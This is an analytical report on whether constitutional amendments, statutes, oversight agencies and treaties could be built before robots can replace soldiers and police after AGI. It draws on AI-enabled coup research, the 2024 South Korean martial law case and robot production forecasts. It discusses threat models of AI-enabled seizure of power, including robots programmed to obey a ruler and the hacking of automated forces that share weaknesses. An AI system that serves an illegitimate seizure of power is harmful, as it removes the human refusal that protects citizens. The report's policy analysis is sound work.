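# How long checks on power take to build, compared with how soon robots could replace soldiers and police

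## What is being compared, and when each clock starts and stops

Governments depend on soldiers and police officers to enforce their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. A robot that could do the same work would refuse only if someone had designed it to. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect such robots to become possible some time after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, but they disagree widely about how long after. Before the robots arrive, legislatures and governments can put limits on them by amending a constitution, passing a law, opening an oversight agency or concluding a treaty, all of which take time.

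The comparison is between the date when a ruler could do without human enforcers and the date when a given limit starts to bind that ruler. Both dates are hard to define, and a careless choice of starting or finishing point can reverse the result.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Even dictators rely on others to hold power, which is the starting point of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. An order to clear a public square passes from a minister to a general, then to a colonel, a pilot and a line of riot police. Any of them can refuse or, more often, ask for clarification or do the job badly and late.

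A plotter does not need every soldier's support. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers want to avoid killing their own side and to end up with the winner, so each one acts on a guess about what the others will do. Someone who takes the radio station and announces that the army has already changed sides may cause it to do so, even if most of its members dislike the result. Small acts of obstruction matter so much for the same reason. A delay gives opponents time to gather and shows everyone else in uniform that the outcome is still open.

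In a recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which has a constitutional right to demand that martial law end. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, names several officers who obstructed the operation. The troops' helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose, and the helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, though other units did. A commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition in his own possession, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025). Park You-soo, an Assembly security officer who grappled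 with two of the soldiers, recalls in The Korea Times' *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026) that they were clearly well trained and clearly holding back. At about 01:02 the next morning, 190 lawmakers voted to demand an end to martial law, and Yoon lifted it at a cabinet meeting at 04:30.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It held that the vote was possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police" (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, and his appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

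Who refused is less clear than the first accounts suggested. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Army's special forces, said within days that he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out of the building, as Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reported. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to nine years in prison. The judges found that he had played the leading role in sending in special forces and trying to block the vote, though they gave him credit for helping investigators, according to 최 (2026), *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*.

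The government decorated Colonel Cho Sung-hyun for holding back reinforcements, and one team of special prosecutors declined to charge him. A second team then indicted him, on the view that his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders" (Asia Business Daily, *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). According to the timeline in OhmyNews' *내란특검과 달라진 판단...종합특검이 밝힌 '조성현 진술'*, which follows the trial judgment against Yoon, Cho told a unit at 1:04 that its task was to pull everyone out of the Assembly, then warned the same unit to stay away in a call at about 1:20. So the evidence for open defiance at the top is thin, but there is much better evidence for slowness in the middle and at the bottom, and two courts have relied on it.

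Soldiers can have reasons to be slow that robots lack. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) reported that a lawmaker suggested in the days afterwards that the troops were dragging their feet partly because participants in earlier coups had gone to prison. With robots, the threat of prison can deter only the people who command or program them. Davidson adds that under current US law it might be entirely legal to program military robots simply to obey the president. Forethought's coup report describes a less deliberate way this kind of obedience could come about, in which a government under military pressure buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first.

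One objection is that people often obey terrible orders, as other South Korean units showed that night, so a machine that reliably followed the law might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports work on "law-following AI", systems trained to obey the law rather than just their instructions, and points out that AI systems leave records which other systems can inspect. I think the objection is right but incomplete. Soldiers are already reluctant to obey some orders when they enlist. For a robot, someone has to specify in advance which orders it should refuse, test that it does, and protect that behavior from the ruler's own technicians, which takes time like any other reform.

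### Robotic enforcement, AGI and an automated economy

*Robotic enforcement* is the point at which a government could put down internal resistance with machines, without the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers and police. The government might still need some people, such as commanders and repair crews. It reaches this point when it has the ability, even if no government has used it.

Holding down a population is a larger job than seizing a capital. Forethought's coup report observes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where these could keep other forces from intervening. In the interview, Davidson goes further and argues that a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing in a crisis. A coup with loyal machines could therefore come before robotic enforcement in the sense above, though a plotter who counts on human soldiers to stand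 aside still depends on them. Anyone who regards the first loyal robot battalion as the real danger would set the deadline earlier.

AGI is a different milestone from robots that can replace soldiers and police, because it concerns cognitive work. Robotic enforcement also requires robot bodies that can handle stairs and crowds, factories to build them, and armed forces willing to buy them. Forethought's coup report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. Its "advanced AI" thus includes much of what comes after AGI, and its warnings apply to a later moment. Robotic enforcement might also come before AGI if a government had enough autonomous weapon systems, which do not require AGI. These are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once someone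 has activated them.

Full automation of the economy is a later and harder milestone than replacing soldiers and police. It would require machines to do practically all paid work, including the mining, farming and repair that keep the machines running. Enforcement requires a much narrower set of physical skills, and even a clumsy robot with a gun can clear a street. Cost also matters less, because a robot plumber has to compete with a plumber's wages, while a frightened ruler may pay almost anything for a guard that cannot change sides.

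I would put the deadline for new checks at robotic enforcement, because a check that is unfinished by then needs the consent of the ruler it would bind. One could argue for full automation instead, because until then strikes would still constrain a ruler, who could break them up but could not do the strikers' jobs. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because dissatisfaction had spread through so much of society, and the coup report predicts that strikes will lose their force only when AI workers can replace the strikers.

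### The intervals

Four intervals connect these points. The names are working labels rather than established terms.

The *head start* is the time from today to AGI. The *lag* is the time from AGI to robotic enforcement. The *window* is the time left to build a check, which equals the head start plus the lag if work starts today, or only the lag if everyone waits for AGI. A check's *build time* runs from its first formal proposal to the day it works.

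```
today                  AGI                       robotic enforcement
|----- head start -----|---------- lag ----------|
|--------- window, if work starts today ---------|
                       |- window, if work waits -|

proposal         adoption                operation
|----------------|-----------------------|
<-------------- build time -------------->
```

H is the head start, L is the lag and B is the build time. A check formally proposed today is ready in time if B is no greater than H + L. If the proposal waits for AGI, B must be no greater than L. If a proposal has already been under way for a time E, only B − E remains. None of these quantities is known exactly, so the final comparison has to use probabilities.

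L could be negative, as with the autonomous weapons above, in which case a check that waits for AGI would already be late when it starts. Companies and governments are also unlikely to agree on when AGI has arrived, so a plan to start when AGI arrives may start well afterwards.

Past build times are also biased, because proposals that fail never reach operation and so have no build time to count. An average of past build times therefore shows how long a check takes to build if it gets built at all, which is an optimistic picture for a reformer whose proposal may fail.

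### Adoption and operation

The time a check takes to build can be measured to its *adoption*, the day people sign, ratify or vote for it, or to its *operation*, the first day it can constrain someone.

Suppose a parliament votes in year 1 to forbid the police to use armed robots against a crowd without a judge's written approval. The law takes effect in year 2, but it leaves a ministry to define "armed robot" and "crowd", and the ministry publishes its rules in year 3. The law also creates an inspector who may read the robots' logs and order them back to their depot, but the inspector doesn't have the necessary budget, security-cleared staff and working connection to the police computers until year 4. The law is therefore adopted in year 1 and operational in year 4. If robots able to replace the police arrive in year 3, the law is in time by its adoption date, but the inspector can't yet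 check the robots' logs or recall them.

Some parts of a check can start operating before others. A plain prohibition may bind as soon as it takes effect, because an officer can cite it to a superior. South Korea's military lawyers cited the constitution and the Martial Law Act, both already in force, when they objected to searching the election commission. If machines replace officers, there may be nobody to cite the prohibition. Something else must then enforce it on the weapon, such as a software restriction, a second person's authorisation key or an inspector with access. The gap between adoption and operation may therefore widen as forces automate, and estimates based on older laws, which relied on people to apply them, may be slightly too short.

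Similarly, the Assembly's power to demand an end to martial law had been in operation for years, but the vote still depended on lawmakers getting into the building past a police blockade. Some climbed the walls and others never got in.

### The checks to be timed

A *check* is a rule, body or technical limit that can stop or expose an unlawful use of force by those in power. Four kinds need formal action by legislatures or states, and each starts operating in a different way.

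| Check | Adoption | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment | The required bodies ratify it | Courts can hold the government to it and officials carry out the judgments |
| Major statute | The legislature passes it and the head of state signs | The detailed rules exist and someone can enforce them |
| Oversight agency | Its founding law passes | Its staff have access to the machines and the power to act on what they find |
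| Arms-control treaty | States sign, and later ratify | The treaty has entered into force and parties can detect a breach |

An agency usually needs a statute first, so its build time includes the time needed for the statute. A treaty has an additional intermediate date, its *entry into force*, when it becomes binding, often long after signature.

Other measures avoid most of this process. A defence ministry can issue a directive to its own forces or write conditions into its purchasing contracts. AI developers can train their systems to refuse certain orders and publish the rules they train for in documents called model specifications. Legislators can pass a provision faster by attaching it to a *must-pass bill*, one that the legislature has to pass every year, such as the US defence authorisation act. They can also adopt a *trigger clause*, which takes effect only when a stated event occurs,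 so that the debate happens beforehand. If the clause relies on inspectors, someone still has to hire them before the event.

Forethought's policy paper favours several of these measures and says that the more we can achieve without constitutional change the better, because such change is hard. It also acknowledges that the quickest option is weak. In the United States, it says, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapon systems, and the department could rescind it at any time. A constitutional amendment is slow to pass for much the same reason that it is hard to undo. A directive can take effect almost at once, but an official who answers to the person it restrains can revoke it just as quickly.

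## How soon after AGI robots could be built in large numbers

AGI is software that a company can copy onto more computers almost at once, but robots have to be manufactured. Someone has to write a control system that can steer a body through a crowd, design a body that lasts, build the factories and find the parts. Forecasts of how long this takes range from about a year to several decades, mostly because forecasters disagree about which step will be slowest. The date of AGI matters too, because robot makers are expanding quickly and more factories would already be running if AGI came later.

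### When AGI might arrive

Forecasters often mean different things by AGI. Jason Lee (2026) compares several forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. In the *State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP, an expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

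The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder" rather than AGI. It defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. This milestone is narrower than AGI, so it should come earlier. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's forecasts became slightly earlier again in August. The group assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its forecasts leave out any government slowdown.

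| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Head start, counted from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* (October 2026) | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Up to 1 year |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (April 2026) | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | About 1.5 years, plus the time from Automated Coder to AGI |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project (August 2026) | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 3 to 8 years, plus the same |
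| LEAP expert panel (April–May 2026) | AGI, by the panel's definition | Median 2050 | About 23 years |

Past forecasting errors are a reason to doubt the late dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

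Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or the best-known benchmark trend implied. Both writers can be right if AI passes tests well before it can handle messy work. AGI here means doing people's work, so Naam's evidence is more directly relevant, though it covers only a few months at two companies. A head start of two to ten years seems a reasonable basis for planning, with a real chance that it will be shorter or longer.

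### What factories turn out today

Counts of humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape) differ even for 2025. The research firm Omdia put shipments at about 13,000, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates production at 16,000. The market research firm IDC counted about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026).

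Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary more for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026), and IDC about 25,000, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, Tao and Zhang (2026) reported in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The firms may differ on what counts as a humanoid or as a shipment. The three research firms' growth rates are closer, with shipments four to five times those of a year earlier, which means a doubling every five or six months.

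Counterpoint's count of humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2026 had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). China itself expects to make over 100,000. PrimeBOT, which sells consumer robots for about $3,000, went from its 5,000th unit to its 10,000th in two weeks, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. At that rate, this one company would make about 130,000 a year.

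Most of these humanoids do little useful work. Entertainment, research and collecting training data accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Growth in the third quarter came mainly from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still running trials. Denain and Rivière therefore think the humanoid trend is probably anomalous. They trust the trend for quadrupeds (four-legged robots) more, because buyers use those for inspection, security and surveillance. Makers produced about 81,000 quadrupeds in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months.

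Factories make far more drones, about 16 million in 2025, and the recent doubling time of 33 months would imply about 21 million in 2026.

Denain and Rivière also extend each trend to 2031, when the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds and 312 million drones. These look like cumulative totals rather than one year's output, since drone production at its current pace would reach only about 73 million a year by then. The humanoid figure is the least certain. The same trend implies roughly 16 million humanoids made in 2030, whereas IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast a little over 510,000 shipments for that year. IDC has since raised its forecast to 750,000, but this is an ordinary market forecast, and AGI could make it far too low.

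### From AGI to a robot that can work

Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the software to control robots will come with AGI, which he defines roughly as this report does. He says that doing every job people can do remotely already takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and that an AI with those skills could run a machine if given one. People have also done skilled work through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, from handling radioactive material to surgery. On this view, machine bodies have been good enough for decades but have lacked a cheap, competent operator.

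Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work. AI can learn office jobs from documents and screen recordings, but data on physical jobs is expensive to gather and the jobs vary more. The supply of training data would then determine how quickly AI automates physical work, and much of that data has to come from robots or from people operating them. China has begun to collect it in government "robot schools", which already account for some of the demand for humanoids.

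*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a far longer delay. Its title refers to the old observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as grasping a cup. The model assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing capacity grows about 22% a year. Machines can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Those two assumptions produce the whole 80-year gap, which would shrink to about 23 years if capacity doubled every year. The numbers illustrate how such a delay could arise and are not a forecast. They are also hard to reconcile with Binder's observation that today's robots can already fold laundry with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

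The software step adds almost nothing to the lag if Binder is right, and an unknown amount if Davidson and Hadshar are right. That amount would probably be smaller for police work than for all physical work, because police work requires a narrower set of skills.

### Factories and parts

Denain and Rivière study how fast humanoid production could grow once an AI can run a humanoid well enough to replace a manual worker. They assume that human managers and engineers are in charge, that there is no superintelligence, and that robots don't build other robots. They begin with cases in which war suddenly raised demand, such as US fighter planes, whose production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War shock and 2.8-fold a year after it. Across the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If a similar shock hit robots at the end of 2027, output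 would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Their estimates are lower when they consider the physical limits on production. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. To make ten million humanoids a year, the world would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Most of the first year would therefore go into building capacity.

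Reducers are the scarcest part. A reducer is a gear unit between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A fairly simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if robot makers bought them all. Suppliers can expand because making reducers does not require clean rooms, as making computer chips does, and Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible under heavy demand. More elaborate hands need more reducers, so a government could build more robots if it accepted simple grippers.

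| Robot | Made in 2025 | Yearly rate at the end of 2030, after a demand shock at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds | About 81,000 | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as the central estimate |
| Drones | About 16 million | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd gets a far higher figure by comparing the mass of cars and humanoids. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. If car plants could turn half that mass into humanoids weighing about 80 kg each, they would make nearly a billion a year, which Todd thinks is possible in under five years. He acknowledges that some other part might run short, and planetary reducers seem likely to, since a billion humanoids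 with six each would take 2,000 times the present world output.

A reader who replied to Todd rejected the comparison with cars, arguing that cars tolerate sloppy assembly while machines with many finely controlled joints need precision work that firms still do by hand. The reader thought the step from laboratory to factory would take 20 years. Todd estimates that without car plants, output doubling every year would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion. Production in 2026 is already about five times his starting figure, which shortens that by about two years. Police work would need far fewer than a billion robots, and if output doubled every year from its 2026 level, it would pass three million a year in about six years.

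### Robots that build robots

In all of the estimates above, human workers limit how fast robots can be built. Once robots can staff the factories, mines and building sites, an economy can put its output into more robots and factories, and its growth depends on how long the machines take to copy themselves.

Binder estimates how soon robots could be built in large numbers from US government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries bought from every other. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. If robots do all the work, the industries together can produce all their own inputs, including labor. Steel, for example, goes into machines that make steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a system can grow. In a simplified example, if machines produce new machines worth 70% of their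 own value each year, and all the new machines start work immediately, the number of machines doubles about once a year.

For the real tables, Binder also gets a doubling about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference, because they are a small part of what the economy produces. He assumes no new technology. He also argues that growth could continue for a long time even if some jobs resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could move over from the other 19, and output could grow 20-fold before the shortage of workers mattered.

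This speed applies to an economy that has already automated, and getting there takes longer. In a simpler model with 71 sectors, Binder finds that total output takes several years to double and that robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. He treats a few years' delay while firms adopt AGI as negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AGI arrives. But for legislators who wait for AGI before they start building a check on power, those few years could be most of the time they have.

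Davidson and Hadshar, who describe their paper as a rough research note, estimate a similar speed using two shorter calculations. In the first, US manufacturers' yearly output is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar reasoning to suggest that robot numbers could double within months.

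But a payback time shows how much investors would want robots, not how fast anyone can build a plant. Doubling in five months would mean putting up factories in weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate of the doubling time to about a year. At the end of their appendix, they more cautiously write "a few years". They note that popular goods such as solar panels and smartphones have doubled about every two years. They also expect it to take years to produce millions of humanoids after someone develops a perfect one.

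Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage before robots do most physical work, in which AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. It needs no progress in robotics, so AGI could speed up robot factories before it can staff them with robots.

The shortest estimates assume superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Todd guesses that it could make the build-up two to ten times faster than anything in history. Another reader who replied to him guessed that output would reach a billion humanoids a year about a year after superintelligence, if it directed every step and governments waived the usual rules. The reader called these wild guesses. They also count from superintelligence, so the time between AGI and superintelligence must be added to get the lag after AGI. I give the billion-a-year guess some weight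 only because police work might need a thousandth as many robots.

### Why it could take decades

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who covers self-driving cars and robots, thinks forecasts like these ignore how slowly things go in the physical world. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR debate when "self-sufficient AI" will arrive, meaning AI and machines that could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. This is a harder milestone than replacing soldiers. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years.

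Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human-like abilities and 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots. He cites Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years before the debate and still aren't everywhere, and Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but will take years more to spread. Similar delays would apply to robots that replace police, but police work needs fewer machines. If output grew by the same percentage each year, from 10,000 robots to 100 million in 10 to 20 years, it would pass a million after 5 to 10 years.

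Lee's doubts about robot hands matter less for robots that police a street than for robots that build and mend other robots. A human hand is full of touch sensors, and a robot has trouble picking something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that poor control software is the bigger obstacle, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps with bigger knobs on machines.

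Repair matters more. Lee doubts that anyone could profitably run a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. A ruler may not care about profit, but still couldn't use robots while they were being repaired. If half were always under repair, the ruler would need twice as many, which would take another year if the number of robots doubled yearly. Lee says, though, that an AI could manage with robots that broke down weekly if a thousand were enough.

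His argument about tacit knowledge hardly applies to rulers who have automated only their police. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, restarting the chip plants might take decades, because so much of what the workers know has never been written down. These rulers still have the workers, and can pay or coerce them. A lack of narrower knowledge, about how to mass-produce robots, could still delay robotic enforcement. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, told Global Times that building a prototype is a separate challenge from setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). It had made 20,000 robots by September 2026, so at least one company already has much of that knowledge.

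Lee also said that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. Shipments have since grown fast, but mostly to theme parks and laboratories, so for now the growth is weak evidence against him.

### Three cases for the lag

The cases below are working assumptions based on these estimates, not published forecasts. Each gives the time from AGI until there are a few million ground robots that could do police work, assuming governments acquire the robots as fast as factories make them. A ruler who could rely mainly on drones might wait much less, because factories already make millions of drones.

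In the fast case, AGI can run existing robot designs almost from the start. Denain and Rivière's trend puts output at 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. If output kept doubling every six months, it would pass three million a year two years later. The middle case is their three-year build-up after a demand shock, plus up to four years for better control software. The slow case allows 5 to 10 years after AGI to develop durable bodies, then another 5 to 10 years to build the first million or so robots at Lee's pace.

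The middle case seems the most likely. The fast case depends on existing robot bodies being good enough and on parts suppliers keeping up, while Lee's strongest objections concern tasks that police robots could leave to people. A longer head start also tends to mean a shorter lag. If AGI came in 2028, the robot industry would still be small, but by 2040 there might already be millions of robots, and the lag could be close to zero.

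| Case | What has to happen after AGI | Lag | Single figure for comparisons | Nearest published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | AGI controls existing robots at once, governments convert car plants, and superintelligence may soon direct the work | 1–3 years | 2 years | Todd, with superintelligence |
| Middle | Control software needs some further work, and factories and parts suppliers expand at a wartime pace | 3–7 years | 5 years | Denain and Rivière; Binder |
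| Slow | Developers first have to make robot bodies durable and cheap to repair, and production then grows gradually | 10–20 years | 15 years | Timothy B. Lee, in Cotra and Lee |

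## How many machines enforcement needs, and how fast forces adopt them

The three cases for the lag assume that enforcement takes a few million ground robots and that governments acquire them as fast as factories make them. Both assumptions could be wrong, probably in opposite directions. A ruler might need far fewer machines, but governments usually take years to buy weapons and learn to use them.

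### What has to be replaced

The simplest estimate is one machine for every soldier and police officer. South Korea has roughly 450,000 active troops and 130,000 police officers. The United States has about 1.3 million active troops and 700,000 to 800,000 state and local police officers. Many of these people repair vehicles or keep records and would never face a crowd, so a ruler could leave them in their jobs.

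A robot can also work longer hours than a person. Staffing a guard post around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes at least four officers working 40 hours each. A robot that spends a quarter of its time charging or under repair covers 126 of those hours, about as many as three officers. On that basis, about 43,000 robots could cover the hours of South Korea's whole police force. Each robot would replace fewer officers in a crisis, when police forces cancel leave and everyone works long shifts.

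The size of existing forces is a poor guide if much of the population resists, because police normally rely on most people obeying the law. The US Army and Marine Corps' 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents as a common minimum. That would be just over a million in South Korea and almost seven million in the United States, more than three times the current number of US soldiers and police combined. The ratio is a rule of thumb for armies fighting armed rebels, often abroad. A government with some public support at home would need fewer personnel.

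Seizing power takes far fewer machines. Forethought says a few battalions have been enough for past coups. A battalion has several hundred to about a thousand soldiers, so that is a few thousand people. A few thousand robots would still lose to an army that decided to fight them, so the plotter has to keep other forces from intervening. Forethought's coup report points out that the plotter could hack those forces if they are automated. If one company's AI had designed most of a country's military systems, they might share the same weaknesses, and a plotter could disable many at once.

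The report also describes a head of state who misuses procurement rules to build a personal guard. Such a guard could take a capital but would be too small to hold a country. It could still give the head of state control of the budget and the factories while the human forces were deciding what to do, which would shorten the wait for the number of machines needed to hold the country.

### How long the factories would take

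Suppose a government receives 50,000 suitable machines in the first year of mass production. That is about the number of ground robots that Ukraine may receive in 2026, according to Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, and about the number of humanoids that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to ship. If yearly output is multiplied by g each year, the total after n years is:

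50,000 × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

If output doubles every year (g = 2), the total is 750,000 after four years and 1.55 million after five, so it passes a million about a third of the way through the fifth year. If output grows tenfold every year, the total is 550,000 after two years and passes a million early in the third. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of machines, assuming that factories deliver evenly through each year.

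| Machines needed | What that number might be enough for | Output doubles yearly | Output grows fourfold yearly | Output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | A coup, if other forces stay out | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 100,000 | Replacing the police and riot troops of a mid-sized country | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 million | Holding down South Korea, at 20 per 1,000 people | 4.3 years | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |
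| 7 million | Holding down the United States, at the same ratio | 7.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.0 years |

Tenfold growth a year is probably out of reach without help from advanced AI. The fastest wartime case that Denain and Rivière list is US synthetic rubber, whose output grew 4.65-fold a year in the Second World War. Humanoid robot shipments are growing about fourfold a year, but from a very small base.

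The number of machines needed matters most when growth is slow. A force that needs 100,000 machines instead of a million gets them almost three years sooner if output doubles yearly, but only one year sooner if it grows tenfold. The buyer's share of output matters in the same way. If output doubled yearly but the government could get only a tenth of it, getting a million machines would take 7.6 years instead of 4.3. Because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots, a ruler elsewhere might well get a small share, or none if Beijing objected.

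### Armed and police robots in 2026

Ukraine uses ground robots on a scale that no police force approaches. The robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. At that rate, missions doubled about every four and a half months. War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* reported that the number of military units using them rose from 117 to 230 between January and May.

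Very few of these missions involve shooting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of ground-robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations, and 2% are combat. In July 2026, an unmanned boat carried an armed ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot drove ashore and fired a machine gun at targets using an AI-assisted aiming system. The brigade that ran the mission thinks it was the first of its kind.

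People still steer the robots, often for hours at a time. Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometers through ground that enemy drones can reach, and operators switch between radio, satellite links and fiber-optic cable to keep control. If the video link breaks, the robot may be stranded in a crater or on an open road. A government policing its own capital would have shorter routes and control of the phone networks, so keeping the robots connected would be easier.

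Ground robots also get destroyed often. Ukraine lost six while trying to rescue one trapped soldier, and the seventh brought him back. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) puts Russian ground-robot losses in August at over 500. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the count for the year had passed 4,000 by late November, although the Ukrainian General Staff's own total since 2022 was only 3,213. The two counts can't both describe the same thing, and both come from one side in the war. Even the lower one suggests that a population with a steady supply of cheap attack drones could wear down a robot force, though unarmed protesters could not.

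Chinese police robots are closer to the enforcement work at issue here, but there are hardly any of them. Nearly 50 traffic robots were working in about eight cities in August 2026, and their maker, SUPCON, expected almost 200 by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*. China has around two million police officers, so even 200 robots would be one for every 10,000 officers. The robots run on wheels, carry no guns and have no power to arrest anyone. They move between preset positions at a junction without remote control, spot riders without helmets and tell them to put one on.

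Robots have cut the pressure on officers at Hangzhou's main junctions by 30% to 50% in rush hour, according to police data reported in LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026). Reuters could not verify SUPCON's claims of fewer violations. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that humanoids patrolled preset routes at the November race as part of a four-point team. An automated police station in Bantian, Shenzhen, has humanoids, robot dogs and drones, which the authorities say are there to assist officers, not replace them (NDTV Profit, *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols*). Some of what is known about the station comes from social media posts.

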